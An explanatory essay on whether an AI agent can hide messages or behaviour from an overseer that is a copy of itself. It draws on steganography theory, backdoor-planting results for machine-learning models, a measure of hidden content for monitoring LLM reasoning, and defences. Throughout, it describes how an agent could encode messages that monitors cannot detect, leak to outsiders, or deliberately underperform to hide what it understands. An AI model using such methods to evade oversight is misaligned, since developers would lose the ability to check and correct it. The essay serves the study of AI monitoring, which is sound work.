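# Can an AI agent hide something from an overseer that is a copy of it?

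## What cryptographic hiding assumes and what a copy of an agent has

An AI agent is a trained system that acts for someone, for example by writing code, answering customers or running experiments. Somebody has to judge whether its outputs are good and whether they contain anything they should not. Where people find that work slow or difficult, developers can give part of it to another AI system, the overseer. One proposal is to use a copy of the agent as the overseer. The developer starts a second instance with the agent's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds to any input, and asks this copy to review what the agent did.

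A copy of the agent is an appealing overseer because it is exactly as capable as the agent, however capable the agent becomes. A weaker overseer may miss what a stronger agent hides, and a stronger overseer may not exist. A developer can run as many copies as its computing resources allow, and each copy has learned whatever the agent learned in training. It therefore seems that the agent cannot keep a secret from a copy.

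Results in cryptography are a reason to examine that inference more closely. Cryptographers can hide a message, or a piece of behaviour, so well that no feasible inspection finds it, provided the inspector lacks a short secret called the key. Whether a copy of the agent lacks the key is less obvious than it looks.

### The detection game

Cryptographers define good hiding by means of a game. There are two systems, alike on the surface, and one of them hides something. A referee tosses a coin, hands one of the two to an inspector and asks which it is. The inspector may run any feasible computation, meaning roughly one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Blind guessing gives the right answer half the time, so what counts is the inspector's advantage over guessing:

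advantage = | Pr(answers "hiding" when holding the hiding system) − Pr(answers "hiding" when holding the clean system) |

An inspector's advantage is 0 if they guess and 1 if they are never wrong. Their share of right answers is one half plus half the advantage. Cryptographic undetectability means that every feasible inspector without the key has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than one over any power of the key's length as the key gets longer.

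The rules also specify what the inspector may look at. In black-box inspection, the inspector can only submit inputs and read outputs. In white-box inspection, the inspector can also see the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes on its way to an answer. A guarantee against black-box inspection does not extend to white-box inspection. The hidden thing can be a message or a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input (the trigger) sets off.

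Steganography, the hiding of a message inside ordinary-looking content, shows how a sender could pass such a test. Suppose the last binary digit of every pixel in a photograph is random camera noise. The sender encrypts a message, which turns it into digits that no feasible computation can distinguish from random ones, and writes them over the noise. An inspector without the key can't feasibly tell whether the photograph contains a message. Someone with the key can tell almost every time by decrypting the digits and seeing whether the result is a message or gibberish.

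### What makes something a key

Four properties give a key its power, and a secret inside an AI system might have some of them without the others.

The inspector lacks it. This sounds too obvious to state, but no theorem about undetectability covers an inspector who holds the key.

A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, and it has too many possible values to guess: 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would take about eleven trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the present age of the universe, and half that on average to find the right one. In the game, an inspector who tries 2^80 keys (over a trillion trillion) and then gives up gains an advantage of about one in 280 trillion. The key takes up only 16 bytes, the same space as eight 16-bit weights, in a model that may have billions of weights.

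A long key protects only against guessing, and a mathematical shortcut can remove most of that protection. This happened in July 2026 to HAWK, a digital signature scheme then under evaluation by the US standards agency NIST. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the scheme after it had passed two years of expert review. For the smallest test version, this cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

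A key must also be exactly right to work. With a well-designed cipher, a guess with 127 of the 128 bits right produces output as meaningless as a guess with half of them right, so the guesser cannot tell from the failure how close they came. Most secrets are different, because someone who half knows a plan, or has a rough idea of a rule, can usually do something with it.

Finally, a cryptographic system should stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the key, a principle the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in the 19th century. The American mathematician Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". The principle fits the case of the copy rather well, because an overseer with the agent's weights knows the system about as thoroughly as anyone could. A designer who follows it can safely reveal the whole system, provided that the key is not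 stored inside.

### Guarantees that rest on unproved assumptions

A proof of undetectability is nearly always conditional. It shows that an inspector who could win the game could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, but nobody has proved that it is. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) makes this point about public-key cryptography, in which a user publishes one key and keeps its partner private. It notes that many such schemes have a proof that an efficient attack would solve a particular problem, but that the difficulty of that problem remains an open question.

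The most basic assumption is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output for a random input, no feasible computation can find an input that produces that output. SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint, is a candidate one-way function.

If one-way functions exist, then P differs from NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Anyone can quickly check a proposed input to a one-way function by running the function and comparing the result, so if P equalled NP, there would also be a fast way to find the input. P versus NP was still open as of 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's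 weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. Researchers generally expect the two classes to differ. Even a proof that they do would not establish that one-way functions exist, because it would show only that some problems in NP have hard cases, whereas a key has to be hard to find in the typical case.

Three expert beliefs about computational hardness were disproved in October 2026. Theorists had long assumed that no algorithm could search a list of n numbers for three that sum to zero (the 3SUM problem) in substantially fewer than n² steps, or find all the shortest routes in a network of n points in substantially fewer than n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995, which is a tiny saving but enough to refute both hypotheses. Later that month, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, from which researchers had derived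 many other hardness results. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows as 2^(cn) in the number of variables n, for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm is nowhere near fast enough to give comparable speed-ups for every problem in NP. It doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. There has also been progress towards proving that some problems are hard. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow calls this the year's most important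 result in computational complexity so far, but says it supplies no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. He still considers the P versus NP question "far out of reach for man or machine".

Trust in a particular one-way function such as SHA-256 rests largely on years of failed attacks, so it arguably resembles the old trust in the hardness of 3SUM more than the trust in P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints its writer's list, drawn up two years earlier, of reasons to believe that certain problems are hard. For 3SUM, the list has little more than the fact that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, which turned out to be poor evidence. The argument for P ≠ NP is better, because a fast algorithm for one central problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Still, reducing an exponent by 0.0008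 would not matter to anyone who relies on a 128-bit key.

Some cryptography in daily use may also be weaker than assumed. On 2 December 2026, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The three US government bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat and named no algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from guidance issued the same day that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for public-key systems, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst was less confident, because the NSA's earlier advice already specified the larger alternatives. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the findings remain secret, as Soghoian (2026) stresses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

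Even if Valsorda's inference is correct, it does not apply to every kind of key. In a public-key system, an attacker can try to exploit the mathematical relation between the published key and the private one, but a plain 128-bit secret shared between two parties has no published counterpart.

If the hardness assumptions behind a hiding method fail, any inspector with enough computing power may find what is hidden, whether or not it is a copy of the agent. The question about copies is therefore worth asking only when the assumptions hold and an inspector that is not a copy would fail.

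### An overseer with the same knowledge

An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still fail to oversee it. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) describes an agent A and a smarter overseer B. A produces an output y, and B rewards it with B(y), B's estimate of the output's true value U(y). The arrangement works if B's estimate is efficient relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict in which direction B will err. A then expects the highest reward from producing something of real value. If A knows where B goes wrong, it can aim for outputs that B overrates.

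Now let O be SHA-256, and let B want strings that are hashes of inputs beginning with 111. A picks any x and submits O(111x), knowing that it qualifies. B would have to reverse the function to know this, and being smarter than A doesn't help. In another of jessicat's examples, B wants pictures of cats without hidden messages. B can't tell whether a picture contains a message, so it has to give A the same reward either way.

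Sudoku is a more familiar example. A solves a puzzle that has many solutions and shows B only part of its answer. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds do not match A's part, so B cannot tell whether that part can be extended to a full solution.

In all these cases B lacks information, and its ability does not make up for that. jessicat therefore considers letting B see A's thought processes as well as its output, but notes that B would then have to understand something about A's mental architecture. A copy of A has the same architecture, but an agent can run on an architecture without understanding it.

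In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put forward the premise behind the use of copies, which is that two systems with the same knowledge and abilities would give equal estimates of an action's value. If this holds for A and B, then B(y) equals A's own estimate of U(y) for every output y. The output that A expects B to rate highest is then the one A considers best, so A has nothing to gain from concealment.

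However, the premise requires more than identical weights. A copy has the agent's weights, but it may not have the same prompt, random draws or activations, and Christiano himself objected that an agent may learn things during its work that its overseer does not know. The premise also doesn't constrain what an overseer does with its estimates, so an overseer can satisfy it by reaching the right estimate and still be useless because it reports a different one.

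### Where a secret can be, and what a copy can do with it

A secret can be in the weights. If training has fixed a key there, every copy of the model has it from the start.

The secret can be in the run-time state, which is everything that exists only during one run: the prompt, the random draws, the activations and the intermediate results. For example, when the agent picks a random x and outputs O(111x), x is part of that state. A new instance given only the output does not have x, although the developer could record the run and pass the record on.

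The secret can also be kept outside the model, by a person or another program. For example, someone who tampers with a model during training can keep the key on a laptop. If a developer then makes ten thousand copies of the model, none of them will contain the key.

So whether a copy has the secret depends partly on where the secret is stored. Even if the secret is in the copy's weights and affects its behaviour, the copy may still be unable to report it, that is, to state it in words. Similarly, a fluent speaker follows rules of grammar that she could not write down.

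Willingness to report means that a model that can state something does so when asked. A copy has the agent's dispositions as well as its knowledge, so if training has made the agent reticent on some subject, the copy starts out equally reticent. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to reveal what it knows but does not say.

The detection game distinguishes inspectors only by whether they have the key. It treats the inspector as a computation that makes the best use of whatever it has. The definition therefore doesn't cover an inspector that has the key but can't put it into words, or one that could but keeps quiet.

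## Hidden messages locked with a key the agent carries

Suppose training has left a key in an agent's weights, and the agent uses it to hide messages to other instances of itself in ordinary-looking reports. Every copy also has the key, so in this case a copy should be a better overseer than any outsider.

The usual model of hidden messages comes from *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two prisoners, now usually named Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a channel that the warden reads. If he sees any sign of a code, he puts them both in solitary confinement. Plain encryption would give them away because it produces gibberish, so their messages have to look like ordinary letters.

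The warden may know everything about Alice and Bob's method except the key, which they agreed on before their arrest. If an AI agent takes Alice's place, the overseer is the warden, and Bob is the recipient, who could be another instance of the same model, a later run that reads the agent's notes, or someone outside.

### Two definitions of a secure hidden message

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. Ordinary messages follow one probability distribution, P_C, and messages with something hidden in them follow another, P_S. The hiding method is ε-secure if

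D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)] ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. This quantity, the relative entropy, is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The method is then perfectly secure, and the warden can only guess, however much computing power he has.

If ε is small but positive and he never accuses an innocent prisoner, he still misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is 99.3% for ε = 0.01. The protection weakens with each message, because the relative entropies of independent messages add up. After 1,000 messages at 0.01 each, the guaranteed chance that he has noticed nothing is only about one in a thousand.

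A cipher can keep a message's content secret without hiding that the message exists. In one of Cachin's examples, a cipher protects the content perfectly, but the warden always detects the hidden message because all ordinary messages have an even number of ones and all altered messages have an odd number.

Two years later, *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, replaced the all-powerful warden with one limited to feasible computations. In their version of the detection game, the warden may first draw as many ordinary messages as he likes. He then gets access either to Alice's hiding procedure, running with a key he doesn't know, or to a source of ordinary messages of the same length. He can repeatedly choose what Alice is to hide before he says which of the two he has. The method is secure if his advantage over guessing is negligible.

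Hopper and colleagues proved that secure methods of this kind exist if and only if one-way functions do. The ordinary traffic must also be unpredictable enough, since prisoners who may send only one fixed sentence cannot hide anything. Both definitions depend on an accurate description of that traffic. Cachin points out that encrypted digits are perfectly hidden among random digits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random digits.

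### A warden who has the key

A warden that is a copy of the agent can write any number of ordinary reports in the agent's manner, so it knows the agent's normal output better than any outsider. This doesn't help it detect hidden messages, because the warden in Hopper and colleagues' definition already has unlimited ordinary messages and still fails. Whether the copy can detect them depends on whether it has the key.

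Bob needs a way to tell whether a letter contains a hidden message. Cachin assumes that he knows whether Alice is hiding anything, while Hopper and colleagues also discuss a decoder that outputs "fail" when a text contains no valid message. Suppose each hidden message includes a check of 20 binary digits, calculated from the rest of the message much as the last digit of a credit card number is calculated from the others. Anyone with the key can unlock a text and see whether the check matches.

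Unlocking an innocent text produces digits that are as good as random. They match the check with probability 2^(−20), or about once in a million. If unlocking always recovers a message that is there, the copy's advantage is

1 − 2^(−20) ≈ 0.999999

and it gives a wrong answer about once in 2.1 million rounds of the game. A warden without the key is wrong half the time. Hopper and colleagues' definition requires only that Bob recover a message two times out of three, though error-correcting codes can raise that rate. At two out of three, the copy would still be right in 83% of rounds, and nearly all its mistakes would be missed messages.

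In the game, half the systems are hiding something, whereas a real agent might hide something very rarely. If ten reports in ten million contain a message, the copy finds all ten and also raises nine or ten false alarms. A 40-bit check would reduce the chance of any false alarm to about one in 100,000. Bob has the same problem with false alarms as the warden, so the prisoners, who choose the length of the check, have a reason to make it longer even though they have no reason to help the warden. If the hidden message is a few lines of English, its readability also serves as a check.

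A hidden message is harder to detect when it is a single yes or no with no built-in check that it's real. Unlocking any text with the key gives a yes or a no, so the copy can't use the key to tell whether anyone hid an answer there. Bob can't tell either, unless he and Alice have agreed on which letters he should read. If that agreement is in the weights, the copy knows it too, but if Bob learns it from his prompt, the copy needs to see the prompt. In general, a copy can detect hidden messages as well as Bob can if everything Bob relies on is in the weights.

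This makes it harder for instances of a model to conspire without earlier contact. They can only be sure of having their weights and public information in common, and a third instance would also have any key they share on that basis.

### Messages the sender cannot unlock

The copy loses its advantage if Alice never had the key that opens her messages. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) defines a form of hiding that uses two keys. Bob publishes a locking key and keeps the unlocking key to himself. Its example is a government employee who wants to leak a story to a newspaper reporter. The reporter can print his locking key in the newspaper every day, so the employee needs no earlier contact with him and no key of her own.

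In von Ahn and Hopper's version of the game, the warden has the locking key too. He can dictate messages for Alice to hide and lock messages himself for comparison. Von Ahn and Hopper proved that, under standard assumptions about public-key cryptography, he can still tell whether Alice is hiding messages only negligibly better than by guessing.

A copy of an agent that carries only a locking key is in this warden's position. The copy can't check a guess about what the agent hid by locking the guess and comparing the result with the agent's report, because locking involves random choices and the same message produces a different text each time. Even with all the sender's weights, the copy does no better than chance at telling whether a finished text hides a message.

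The copy may still know when the agent would lock a message, because it would presumably do the same in the same situation. In principle, it could tell the developer that it carries a key and when it would use it. The developer would then know that some of the agent's reports probably contain hidden messages, but not which ones.

Von Ahn and Hopper also consider a warden who sends Bob texts of his own and watches for a reaction. They propose that Alice sign her messages digitally, so that Bob ignores anything without her signature. This works less well against a warden that is a copy of Alice, because her signing key is in the weights they share. The copy could write to Bob in her name, and if the developer could observe Bob, his response would give him away.

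With two-key hiding, other instances of the agent can't read the messages, so an agent could use it to leak information to an outsider but not to coordinate with its copies. It also rests on stronger assumptions than shared-key hiding. A warden with unlimited computing power could work out the unlocking key from the published one, so perfect security in Cachin's sense is impossible. If mathematicians later broke the scheme, a developer who had kept the agent's old reports could test them for hidden messages.

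Two instances with no shared secret can also agree on a new key by exchanging messages that look ordinary. Von Ahn and Hopper give a method and prove it secure under a standard assumption. The key comes from random choices each instance makes during its run, so a third copy that reads the whole exchange does not have the key.

### Measuring a message by its usefulness

These definitions all compare a suspect text with ordinary text. They are hard to apply to a language model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem, because nobody has a sample that is certain to be free of hidden content. Collecting one would require already knowing which reasoning hides something. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, therefore compare how useful the same text is to a Receiver, who knows the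 code, and to a Sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who does not.

An auditor chooses a task with known answers and a way to score them. The usable information I that a text gives a reader is the improvement it makes to that reader's best achievable average score:

I = (best score with the text) − (best score without the text)

steganographic gap = I(Receiver) − I(Sentinel)

Dividing the gap by I(Receiver) gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1. Suppose both readers are right 50% of the time without the text. With it, the Receiver is right every time and the Sentinel 55% of the time. The text raises the Receiver's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 5, so the gap is 45 points. The normalised gap is 0.9, which means nine tenths of the text's usefulness is available only to someone who knows the code.

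The older kind of definition is a special case in which the task is to say whether a text contains a hidden message, and the Receiver is assumed to always know. The normalised gap is then 1 if the hiding is perfectly secure, because the text doesn't help the Sentinel, and 0 if the Sentinel can always tell.

When the key is in the weights, a copy of the agent also has it and can decode the message as the Receiver does. Anwar and colleagues tested this with three versions of a small model that tracked a coin through a series of flips. One version reasoned openly, one used a code word for each side of the coin, and one used two code words for each side. The normalised gap was about zero whenever the Receiver and the Sentinel were the same version. For text by the version with two code words per side, the gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel was the version that reasoned openly, and 0.29 when it was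 the version with one code word per side, which shared half of those code words.

Half of the vocabulary gave the Sentinel most of the benefit, whereas a cryptographic key has to be complete. Models that had never learned the smaller vocabulary also worked it out more often when they could reason for longer.

A copy shares the agent's secret code, so a developer who used one as the Sentinel would measure a gap of zero no matter how much the agent was hiding. A copy is useful as the Receiver, but the Sentinel has to be a different model. A good Sentinel is hard to find because it ideally has all of the agent's abilities but not its code. A different model may lack the code but also be less capable, and then even an innocent text can help the Receiver more than the Sentinel. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several Sentinels and taking the gap more seriously if it persists with capable ones.

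An earlier version of the agent, from before it learned the code, is a natural candidate, although models related to the agent may understand more than expected. When a specially trained GPT-4.1 wrote in cipher, Sentinels built on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those built on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues think that related models may share tendencies that help with decoding, or that the newer models' stricter safeguards may have interfered.

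With two-key hiding, the agent's copy can no longer use the hidden content, because it holds only the locking key. The true Receiver is the outsider with the unlocking key. A developer who put the copy in the Receiver's place would find no gap and might wrongly conclude that there was no message.

The definition also excludes hidden information that doesn't help with the auditor's task. A watermark that identifies the company behind a model is hidden information, but it produces no gap on unrelated tasks. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them but is useful for a task not on the list.

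They also prove that a message can be useless even to someone with the key until that person learns a further fact about the surroundings. A copy tested without that fact would gain nothing from the text, but it could still detect the message if the message carried a check. The two kinds of definition can therefore give different results for the same text, so an overseer with the key has reason to try both tests.

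### Having a code and being able to use it

The comparison is practical because the copy only has to do better on the task with the text than without it, and doesn't have to explain anything. But the definition refers to the best score a reader could achieve, and Anwar and colleagues estimate that score by prompting the model. If a copy has the code but doesn't apply it when prompted, the measured gap will be too small.

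The researchers saw something like this in an experiment with loan applications. They trained a model to write summaries that were negative in tone for English applicants and positive for Welsh ones, without naming the nationality. In the data, the English applicants were always rejected and the Welsh always accepted. Using the summaries, the trained model predicted the loan decision with 88% accuracy. But the summaries did not help it at all when it was asked for the applicant's nationality, though the researchers tried to find a prompt that worked. The model had learned to choose a tone based on nationality but apparently could not use the tone to work out the nationality.

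A copy of the agent may fail to read a hidden message even with the rule for hiding it in its prompt. Current models can hide short messages in ordinary-looking text, though not reliably. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), three models each wrote texts under a stated rule, then tried to read their own texts with the same rule in the prompt. In 168 of 7,200 cases, the model failed to recover a message that a simple program could reconstruct. Some of these failures may be easy to fix. On 72 texts by another model, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 5 messages when it had only the rule, and 57 when it also had instructions for extracting the hidden symbols.

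A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has read the hidden message. Tailor and colleagues changed a single character of the message in 58 texts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the original message for 44 of them. This suggests it was partly guessing a likely word.

A real cipher leaves less room for error than any of these codes. One wrong step in decrypting a message can produce gibberish, which is also the result of trying to decrypt an innocent text. A copy that has the key but makes mistakes with it may therefore be no better at detecting hidden messages than a warden without the key. The copy may also know how to encrypt but not how to decrypt, since these are separate procedures and training might have taught it only the first.

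However, if other instances of the agent read the messages meant for them, the model must be able to unlock those messages in at least some circumstances. A copy in the same circumstances could unlock them too. The developer's task is then elicitation, which means using a prompt or further training to get the copy to unlock messages for the overseer as it already does for Bob.

The copy might also understand the message and pretend not to. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a Receiver could deliberately do badly on the auditor's task to close the gap. They argue that this would be difficult because a Receiver that ignored the text would look suspicious. It would have to do about as well as the Sentinel, and the developer can keep the Sentinel's identity secret or use several Sentinels at once.

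## Planted backdoors whose key is never in the weights

A copy can unlock an agent's shared-key messages because the key is in the weights. But someone can keep a backdoor's key outside the model instead of in the weights, so that the model responds to a trigger that neither it nor any copy of it can produce.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such backdoors are possible. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But a dishonest company can build the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as in the last digits of the amount requested, gets it approved. The company can then sell those changes to applicants.

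In the formal version, the dishonest trainer's procedure produces a model and a backdoor key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter an input so that the model gives the opposite answer. The inspector plays the detection game with this model and one from the honest training procedure.

### A trigger that only the key holder can sign

One of the two main results uses digital signatures. The owner of a signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching checking key can verify the signature. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their own choosing.

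The backdoored model and every copy of it contain a key for checking signatures, but the trainer keeps the key for making them. Almost no input carries a valid signature, and on inputs without one the model answers exactly as the original would. If an input does carry one, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, a backdoor of this kind exists for every training procedure and is undetectable under black-box inspection.

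An inspector who only runs the model learns how it behaves on ordinary inputs, but is about as unlikely to find a valid signature by luck as to guess a long key.

An inspector who reads the weights may be able to see that the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not try to hide the signature check from white-box inspection. The inspector still can't feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

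Questioning a copy won't produce a working trigger either. The copy answers by running the weights on the questions, which is a feasible computation. If some series of questions could get a working trigger out of it, the questioning would be a feasible way to forge signatures, which the security of the signature scheme rules out. The same argument applies to training the copy further or searching its activations. At best, an honest copy with access to its own weights could report that they contain something like a signature check, which an outside engineer could also discover.

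An engineer who has located the signature check can identify past attacks by running it on the model's logged inputs to see which ones carried a valid signature. Finding these inputs doesn't let the engineer produce a new trigger, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

Further training may not remove the backdoor, because any neural network can provably be converted into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. An engineer who recognised the signature check could presumably still remove it by hand.

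### Weights that pass for ordinary random numbers

The other main result is about white-box inspection and covers far fewer models. It applies to small networks with a single hidden layer between input and output. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. Goldwasser and colleagues studied two versions, one using random Fourier features, in which the hidden units compute cosines, and one using ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged.

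The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draws, giving them a faint regularity along one secret direction, which is the key. Shifting an input slightly along that direction reverses the model's answer.

Even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers, the inspector can't feasibly tell the tampered model from an honest one. For the cosine version, telling them apart would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The ReLU version relies on the difficulty of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

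Seeing all the weights doesn't help an inspector, because they look like ordinary random numbers along every direction that a feasible search is likely to try. An inspector with unlimited computing power could find the secret direction, and could also work out a signing key from its checking key. Strictly, then, the weights contain information about both keys, but no feasible computation can extract it. A copy has no advantage over any other inspector, because although it uses the tampered numbers every time it runs, no part of it computes the secret direction. An honest copy also couldn't report that something looks odd, as it could with the signature check.

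This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version avoids. Anyone who sees an input before and after the trainer alters it can get the key by subtracting one from the other. The key may also give the trainer little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the cosine version, an outsider without the key can efficiently produce altered inputs that work even better than the trainer's. The 2022 theorem shows that the tampering is undetectable, but not that it lets the trainer do anything an outsider can't.

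Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem in a class of deeper networks. These also start with a fixed layer of random numbers, which compresses the input into fewer values. The later layers can be trained, as long as they neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets the trainer change an input a lot while barely changing the output, so a system might treat two very different images as nearly the same. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no feasible method finds such a pair of inputs without the key.

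Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, this limit is 0.1, which would make the inspector right in 55% of rounds. That advantage is small, but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but nobody can feasibly find them. The dishonest trainer generates the random layer together with a secret that reveals the pairs. A backdoored network therefore differs from an honestly trained one almost entirely in what its trainer knows, and a copy that examined itself perfectly would find almost nothing to tell the two apart.

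### How far this is from a language model

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) write that the networks in the 2022 white-box result "bear little resemblance" to the deep networks in use. They extended a white-box guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers by comparing the backdoored model with a version of the original that has random noise in its weights. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on a small network for 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, and left exactly how undetectable it is at that size to later work.

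A language model has many layers, and developers normally train nearly all of its weights. Nobody has proved that a backdoor planted in such a model's initial random numbers would survive training.

For language models, research has made more progress on hiding a backdoor's trigger than on hiding the backdoor's existence. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier construction for transformers, the standard design for language models. No attacker with feasible computing power can set off that backdoor without the key, even if they can see the weights, but an inspector who can see the weights may still be able to detect that the backdoor exists.

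Other researchers have achieved white-box undetectability for some language models with obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling a program so that it still works but people can learn as little as possible from its code. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. The method also requires the honest models used for comparison to contain scrambled programs, which ordinary language models don't contain.

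A developer who inspects a language model today may therefore have a chance of noticing a cryptographic backdoor, but a copy of the model does not help find the input that triggers it.

### An honest copy with nothing to confess

Suppose a developer asks an honest copy of a backdoored agent whether any input would make it misbehave. The copy truthfully says that it knows of none, and so would a copy of a clean agent. Better elicitation can't help, because the model doesn't know the trigger. In this case, the backdoor stays hidden even though the copy is completely honest.

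Copies also share the backdoor. If the bank asks more copies of the classifier to review an altered loan application, they make the same mistake, so agreement among ten copies is no more reassuring than one copy's decision.

One could object that a planted backdoor isn't a case of an agent hiding something, because it is the trainer who keeps the secret. The agent doesn't know the trigger and can't produce it, so it can't choose to set off the backdoor or plan around the trigger. Its copy is equally ignorant, so the case doesn't violate Christiano's premise that systems with the same knowledge and abilities give equal estimates of an action's value.

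This is a good reply if the question is whether an agent can knowingly deceive its copy. But a developer also wants to know what the agent will do after deployment, when outsiders may write some of its inputs. A copy that doesn't know what the agent will do is then as much of a problem as one that lies about it.

The agent may also come across a trigger. If it receives a signed input, it could save that input and later pass it to another instance, though it couldn't sign a different input. With the white-box backdoor, an agent that saw an input both before and after the alteration could work out the key and use it freely.

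The trainer could be an AI agent. Planting the 2022 white-box backdoor requires control only of the random numbers used in training, and a developer might give an agent that control along with the job of training another model. The new model and its copies would still not have the key, but the agent would have it, at least during the run in which it planted the backdoor.

The reply is stronger for secrets that an agent might pick up in ordinary training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels on training examples. An attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. If training does teach the model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule.

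Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result applies to recovering the rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists, and the defender needs examples of triggers, which it can't get from the weights alone. Still, the result suggests that a model is unlikely to learn a cryptographic lock from labelled examples alone. Existing constructions add the lock in other ways, such as writing it directly into the weights or tampering with the random numbers.

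### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences make a backdoor harmless without first detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper already contained one such defence, called smoothing. Instead of running the model once on an input x, the defender adds random noise to x many times and averages the model's outputs. Let h be the original model, with outputs between −1 and 1, and h̃ the smoothed one. If σ is the size of the noise, then for any two inputs x and y,

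|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs. With σ = 20, two inputs a distance of 1 apart get outputs that differ by at most 0.19, so a small alteration can no longer reverse a clear answer. This holds for any model h, however maliciously someone designed it.

Smoothing reduces accuracy. If the true answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the d-dimensional inputs are evenly spread over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. Doubling the noise σ doubles this bound and halves the earlier bound.

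An attacker who knows the noise level can use a trigger that makes larger changes to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also point out that an attacker can make the model wrong everywhere near a chosen input, so that averaging its outputs over nearby inputs also gives a wrong answer. The model's overall accuracy barely drops because the region is so small.

Their own defence draws its queries from the whole range of ordinary inputs. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong. After 101 repetitions with new values of u, there is only about a 1% chance that half or more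 of the results are wrong.

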